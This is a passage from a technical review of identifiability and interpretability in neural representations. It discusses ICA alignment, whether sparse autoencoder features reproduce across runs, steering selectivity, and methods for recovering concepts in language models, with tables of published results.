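where Δ is the largest distance between two points in the representation and c depends only on its dimension. Autoencoders trained with squared error satisfy the requirement of identical outputs, because the output with the lowest loss is unique. This holds even for a masked autoencoder, which sees only part of an image and cannot reconstruct the rest perfectly.

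The bound is too loose to be informative for most networks. In three dimensions, c is about 18.8, so ε is smaller than Δ only if L is below about 0.0014, which means the decoder would have to preserve distances to within about 0.14%. In higher dimensions, c does not decrease.

The application to language models and classifiers also has a gap. Nelson and colleagues use the result of Roeder and colleagues to fix the decoder's output, but that result fixes the last layer only up to a linear map, while step 1 needs identical outputs. If the layer being studied is the last layer, the decoder is the identity map and L is zero. The theorem would then make the last layer unique up to a rigid map, yet doubling one neuron's activation and halving the matching entry of every token vector leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Using the centred scores as the output closes the gap, but then the whole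 map from the layer to the scores must nearly preserve distances.

Experiments with small autoencoders support the qualitative prediction. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of these networks on handwritten digits and varied how much the decoder could distort distances. As the distortion decreased, the representations agreed better, but reconstruction became worse.

### Independent component analysis after training

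When a representation is determined only up to a linear transformation, its axes are arbitrary, but whitening followed by linear ICA can choose them reproducibly. Whitening transforms the coordinates to be uncorrelated with variance 1, so two such representations then differ only by a rotation or reflection. Linear ICA can then choose the rotation.

Nelson and colleagues prove that if two representations differ only slightly, they still differ only slightly after these steps, except that the order and signs of their coordinates may not match. The coordinates need not be truly independent, but ICA must have a clear best solution, which it lacks when the data follow a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction.

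They tested this on pairs of networks trained on the same data. For each kind of alignment, the table gives the average distance between the two networks' representations of an input after the best alignment, as a fraction of the largest distance in the representation.

| Networks | Reordering only | ICA, then reordering | Rigid map and rescaling | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia language models | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
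| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Reordering alone gave the largest errors, so single neurons matched poorly across runs. ICA closed 25% to 59% of the gap in error between reordering and a rigid map, so it removed only part of the ambiguity. Linear alignment of the language models left an average error of 13% of the largest distance, which is substantial, although Nelson and colleagues call the alignment excellent.

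For the autoencoders, a general linear map fitted much better than a rigid one, which suggests that one network's representation is stretched in some directions relative to the other's. The linear map would have fitted somewhat better anyway, because it has more parameters and the researchers measured the error on the data they used for fitting.

### From agreement to the true factors

Nelson and colleagues show that an autoencoder followed by ICA recovers the true factors under the further assumptions that the factors are independent and not normally distributed, the true mixing function nearly preserves distances, and the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly. The proof for earlier layers then applies with the true mixing function in place of the second decoder. The representation is therefore a nearly rigid map of the true factors, and ICA removes the rotation.

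One example is an image of a white square that moves sideways. Each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so the mixing function preserves distances up to a constant scale. If the square's size also varies, a step changes more pixels when the square is large, so the function preserves distances only approximately. The guarantee is then informative only if the sizes differ by at most a few per cent.

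They also tested the method on four image collections with known factors. Modularity, a score from 0 to 1, measures how far each learned number encodes only one factor. ICA raised the average modularity of a plain autoencoder from 0.39 to 0.65, above the 0.59 of the best method designed for disentanglement. On the one collection of real photographs, which shows a robot arm, modularity rose only from 0.42 to 0.44, below the best disentanglement method's 0.51.

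These tests favour ICA because such collections usually sample each factor independently, as Joshi and colleagues point out. The researchers also used the true factors to choose the training settings, which is impossible when the factors are unknown.

Nelson and colleagues ran a more practical test, applying ICA to a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. They trained a classifier to tell genetically altered cells from unaltered ones, then tested it on plates of cells not used in training. Differences between plates often come from the equipment rather than biology. The scores below, for three of the six genes, give the probability that the classifier ranks a random altered sample above a random unaltered one.

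| Altered gene | Original representation | Whitened | Whitened, random rotation | Whitened, ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.679 | 0.705 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.815 |

ICA gave the best score for all six genes, although its advantage over whitening alone was at most 0.025. The classifier consisted of decision trees, which split the data on one number at a time, so its score depends on the choice of axes. Information about the genetic change was also more concentrated in a few numbers after ICA than after a random rotation. These results are evidence that ICA found more useful axes, but without measurements of the true factors, they don't show that any axis corresponds to a single biological cause.

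## Whether an identified factor is an interpretable one

Researchers who interpret trained networks often attach a meaning to one coordinate or direction, for example by calling a neuron the "French neuron". One argument for identifiability is that it makes such claims more trustworthy:

1. An interpretation says that a coordinate or direction stands for a factor.
2. If an equally good model gives that coordinate another role, the interpretation rests on an arbitrary choice between the models.
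3. If the factors are identifiable, equally good models agree about them, so there is no such choice to make.
4. Identifiability therefore supports the interpretation.

Whether the argument works depends on what "stands for", "equally good model" and "agree" mean.

### Tracking a concept and acting on it

A coordinate can track a factor, so that its value shows, for example, whether a text is French. It can also control the factor, so that raising it makes the network write French and changes nothing else. In a generative model that fits the data exactly, a coordinate recovered component-wise does both, because the learned generator produces data from the changed coordinate. The later layers of a language model are not such a generator, so a direction that tracks one concept may still affect several.

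In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested both properties. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences labelled for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). To correlate two concepts, they repeated sentences in which certain values occur together, such as positive sentiment and science. They compared several methods on the activations of the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

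One method was a linear probe trained with the labels. The others were sparse autoencoders, small networks that express an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction, with its weight, is a feature. The standard version (ReLU) sets negative weights to zero, and Top-K keeps only a fixed number of the largest weights. SpADE makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged. SSAE is trained on the differences between activations for pairs of sentences whose concepts differ, and it has an identifiability guarantee.

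Probes tracked the concepts best until the correlation between concepts reached 0.9, although their MCC began to fall once that correlation passed 0.5. SSAE's MCC was lower but stayed steady even when two concepts were perfectly correlated. Most autoencoder features carried information about only one concept, but capturing all the information about a concept generally took about ten features.

To test whether features also act selectively, the researchers used steering, setting the feature that correlated most with each concept value to five times its maximum activation. Probes on the last layer measured the effects. Selectivity is the change in the target value divided by the total change in all values of the other concepts. Independence compares the same change with the total effect that the other concepts' features have on the target. The table gives averages for a correlation of 0.1.

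| Autoencoder | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. But steering tense can affect nine values of the other concepts, so the average side effect would be about 0.4 times the intended effect, compared with about 0.13 times for a selectivity of 0.84. Stronger correlation did not consistently make steering worse. At a correlation of 0.9, Top-K's selectivity fell to 0.53 on Pythia but rose to 0.67 on Gemma.

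Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 between the predicted and actual changes. The side effects therefore come from each feature affecting several concepts by itself, not from interactions between features. Weaker steering might be more selective, since five times the maximum is far outside the normal range. Even so, SSAE's identifiability guarantee did not make its features selective, and a high correlation with one concept does not show that a feature controls only that concept.

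### One network can have several true descriptions

One objection to the argument is that an interpretation can be true of a given network even if it isn't unique. If a neuron is active only on French text, that is a fact about this network, whatever the neurons in an equivalent network do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. Someone who monitors a single deployed model may only need an interpretation that is true of that model. Uniqueness matters for broader claims, such as that the neuron corresponds to a factor behind the data, or that a retrained model will have a similar neuron.

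Several explanations can also fit one fixed network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which different circuits (parts of a network) reproduced the same behaviour, and different algorithms matched the same network. It also considers the pragmatic response of requiring only that an explanation helps to predict or control the network.

Some conclusions may hold across training runs even if individual features don't. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations. Features from different autoencoder seeds matched poorly, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 (1 means the same direction). But the measured localisation of causal effects stayed stable when the networks themselves were retrained.

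In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) take the stricter view that if two autoencoders find different mechanisms in the same network, they cannot both be correct. They call identifiability a "bare minimum" for some applications. This is too strong if the features only describe the activations. A position on a map can be given by its distances east and north or by its distances north-east and north-west, and both descriptions are correct. Two sets of features conflict only if each is supposed to be the set that the network computes with.

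Even when the list of directions is fixed, the weights on them can be ambiguous. Suppose the list contains (1, 0) for "French", (0, 1) for "past tense" and (1, 1) for "French in the past tense". The activation (2, 1) is twice "French" plus "past tense", but it is also "French" plus "French in the past tense", and both descriptions use two features. Nelson and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can persist even if every training run learns the same directions.

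They also prove that directions and weights are both nearly unique under certain conditions, mainly that reconstruction is accurate, features that occur together have nearly perpendicular directions, and features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. On artificial data, the best version of their method activated almost the same features in every run, with an overlap of 99.7%. On Pythia-160M, the overlap was only 37.5%, slightly below the 39.8% of a standard Top-K autoencoder. A simpler change, allowing negative weights, raised the overlap to 63.1%.

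*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes another remedy, which is to fine-tune the language model together with the autoencoder while forcing the directions to be perpendicular. This can make the features unique, but they then describe the fine-tuned model, not the original.

### Whether repeated training finds the same features

Several studies have measured how many features reappear when an autoencoder is retrained. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) varied only the random seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) also varied the seed, across 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data. *A Testable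 Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) varied the number of features and the source of the data, using models that turn a whole text into one vector.

| Study | Comparison | Matching features |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | different seeds, 131,000 features, Llama 3 8B | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | features found in at least 95% of the other runs | 52% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million against 500 million tokens, Gemma-2-2B | 29% |
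| Peng and colleagues | 4,096 features against all five larger sizes | 69–73% |
| Peng and colleagues | different training data | 26–59% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. Ghosh and colleagues require a match in both the encoder and the decoder, while Peng and colleagues compare only the decoder's directions, which is an easier test to meet.

Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of a ReLU autoencoder's features were stable, compared with 52% for Top-K at similar sparsity, but the ReLU autoencoder explained less of the variance in the activations (83% against 89%). With Top-K, more training reduced the share of features that almost never reappeared, but this share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. These unstable features mattered less for reconstruction than the stable ones.

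Good reconstruction is not evidence that the features are reproducible. After 5 million tokens, the Gemma autoencoder in the table reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features matched.

Peng and colleagues offer a theory of why many features do reappear. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features and that these occur in all combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that any other list of features that describes the activations exactly is less efficient. For example, a single word for "tree beside a sidewalk" would be useful to someone who often sees one, but describing a tree alone would then take a second word to remove the sidewalk. The theory predicts that larger autoencoders keep the most common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. The experimental results broadly match this prediction,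 which supports the theory but doesn't show that every activation is a sum of atomic features.

### Interpreting a whole subspace

When models agree only about a block of factors, identifiability supports interpreting the block but not its individual coordinates. Gerasimov and colleagues show how this can happen in a sparse autoencoder. They generated data from 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Features for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

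The unstable features in GPT-2 may have a similar explanation, because they occupied similar subspaces across runs. But these subspaces covered about 60% of the available dimensions, and subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance, so the overlap is weak evidence for any specific block.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for blocks directly. Their method works as follows.

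1. Collect many activation vectors and apply the same rotation to all of them.
2. Divide the coordinates into small groups, each of which is a candidate subspace.
3. Within each group, find every vector's nearest neighbour, and adjust the rotation to reduce the average distance between neighbours.
4. Merge groups that still share a lot of information, and continue training.

The method assumes that some features exclude one another. For example, the previous word can be "the" or "under", but not both. If one subspace contains all the alternatives for the previous word, the vectors in it lie along a few lines and have close neighbours. A subspace that mixes the previous word with the topic contains many more combinations, so its vectors are further apart. In a test with 40 artificial features, compressed into 12 dimensions and divided into two groups of mutually exclusive features, the method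 recovered the two subspaces almost perfectly.

Huang and Hahn tested their method for finding subspaces on GPT-2, using five pieces of information whose location in the network was roughly known from earlier work. They replaced the activations in one subspace at a time with those from another sentence, and measured how strongly the effect was concentrated in a few subspaces. On a scale from 0 to 1, their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by clustering sparse autoencoder features. They chose the method's settings using the same five tests, which probably favoured it. In one layer, separate subspaces encoded the current word, the previous word, the position and the topic.

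They also gave the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B a text saying that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked it to complete the same sentence. The model could copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". Changing one 256-dimensional subspace disrupted recall but not copying, while changing another 64-dimensional subspace disrupted copying but not recall. Mueller and colleagues often did not find such selective effects when they steered single features.

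The method has a heuristic justification but no uniqueness theorem. It optimizes the subspaces to be as independent as possible, so, like linear ICA, it cannot determine them if the activations follow a spherical normal distribution. Real activations do not follow one exactly, but it is unclear how much this helps to identify the subspaces.

### Concept Component Analysis

Other methods for language models start from an identifiability theorem. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, treat concepts such as tense and topic as hidden variables with a limited number of values. These concepts produce both the text so far, x, and the next token. Their theorem says that the model's representation is approximately

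f(x) ≈ A·ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists the logarithm of the probability of every value of every concept, given the text. A is an unknown matrix and b is a constant vector. The theorem has three conditions:

- The token vectors satisfy the diversity condition from Roeder and colleagues' theorem.
- The text almost completely determines the concepts.
- Any two possible next tokens imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts.

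The last condition is unrealistic. "Walked" and "walks" imply different tenses, so their probabilities for tense are very different. Liu and colleagues defend the condition by saying that each token is related to only a few concepts, but a large difference in one concept is enough to violate it. If the condition did hold closely, the concepts would hardly affect the next token, and the text would be almost useless for predicting that token.

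Even if the formula is correct, many combinations of A and ℓ(x) give the same representation. To choose one, the method assumes that only a few concept values have a high probability for any given text. It applies a sparsity penalty to approximate probabilities instead of their logarithms, because a log-probability of zero means that a value is certain. But every concept must have some value, so if all concepts had two possible values, half of the values would be active in every text, which is not sparse. The assumption is more plausible for concepts with many possible values.

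The researchers tested the method on 27 counterfactual pairs, which differ in a single concept, by comparing its features with the outputs of linear classifiers trained on such pairs. The best version had average correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, against 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. The comparison may favour the new method, because sparse autoencoders set most features to exactly zero, which can lower their correlations. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, the new method often did better, but the differences were not statistically significant. It also did better on nearly all of eight other datasets that tested robustness to changes in the text.

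### A model of concepts over time

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use the order of the tokens. In their model, the activations xₜ at token t are a linear mixture of concepts zₜ, which depend on earlier concepts and on one another:

xₜ = A·zₜ and zₜ = Σ B_τ·z₍ₜ₋τ₎ + M·zₜ + noise.

The matrices B_τ contain the effects of concepts τ tokens earlier, and M contains effects within the same token. Earlier concepts play the role that domains play in the theorems for several datasets, so they must change the distribution of later concepts in enough different ways. The density must also be smooth, and no concept may have an intimate neighbour, meaning a neighbour that is linked to all the concept's other neighbours. Under these conditions, the model with the fewest links among those that fit recovers the concepts up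 to order and scale.

The training method does not match these assumptions because it uses Laplace noise, whose density has a sharp peak and so is not smooth. Normal noise would be smooth, but in a linear model earlier concepts would then change only the means of later ones, which is not enough variation for the theorem. Other arguments might still establish recovery with Laplace noise, since linear ICA can use its non-normality.

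On artificial data, the method had an MCC of about 0.9 with up to 1,024 dimensions, while an earlier nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. The main examples from Pythia-160M use 3,072 features for 768 activations, although the theorem assumes no more concepts than activations.

One of these examples links a feature for "appeals" in legal texts to a later feature for "affirmed". To measure how clearly such links stand out, the researchers divided a link's strength by the standard deviation of all the estimated links. The score was 19.95 for legal texts, compared with 0.54 for a regression on the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. For emails, the scores were 2.66 and 0.74. The new method's penalty shrinks most links towards zero, which by itself raises this score, so the large difference doesn't establish that the links are real.

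### Factors without a familiar name

An identified factor need not match a human concept. The theorem behind Concept Component Analysis defines the hidden variables as human-interpretable, but its conditions don't depend on their being so. Suppose two hidden variables are tense (past or present) and sentiment (positive or negative). Sentiment could be replaced with a variable that is 1 for positive past-tense and negative present-tense texts, and 0 otherwise. Tense and the new variable contain the same information as tense and sentiment, and satisfy the theorem's conditions equally well. Only the extra sparsity assumption could favour sentiment, and it isn't guaranteed to.

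Arguably, identifiability makes naming factors worthwhile even though it isn't meant to supply the names, because a name found for a factor in one model still applies in another. To name a factor, researchers can compare it with labels, look at texts where it is high or low, and test what happens when they change it. A factor without a familiar name might be a useful discovery, or it might remain obscure. Huang and Hahn, for example, found no clear interpretation for some of their smaller subspaces.

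Conversely, a feature can have a convincing description but not be reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable across seeds, but an automatic method produced descriptions that predicted well when some of the features would be active. Someone reading only those descriptions could not have told that the network was untrained.
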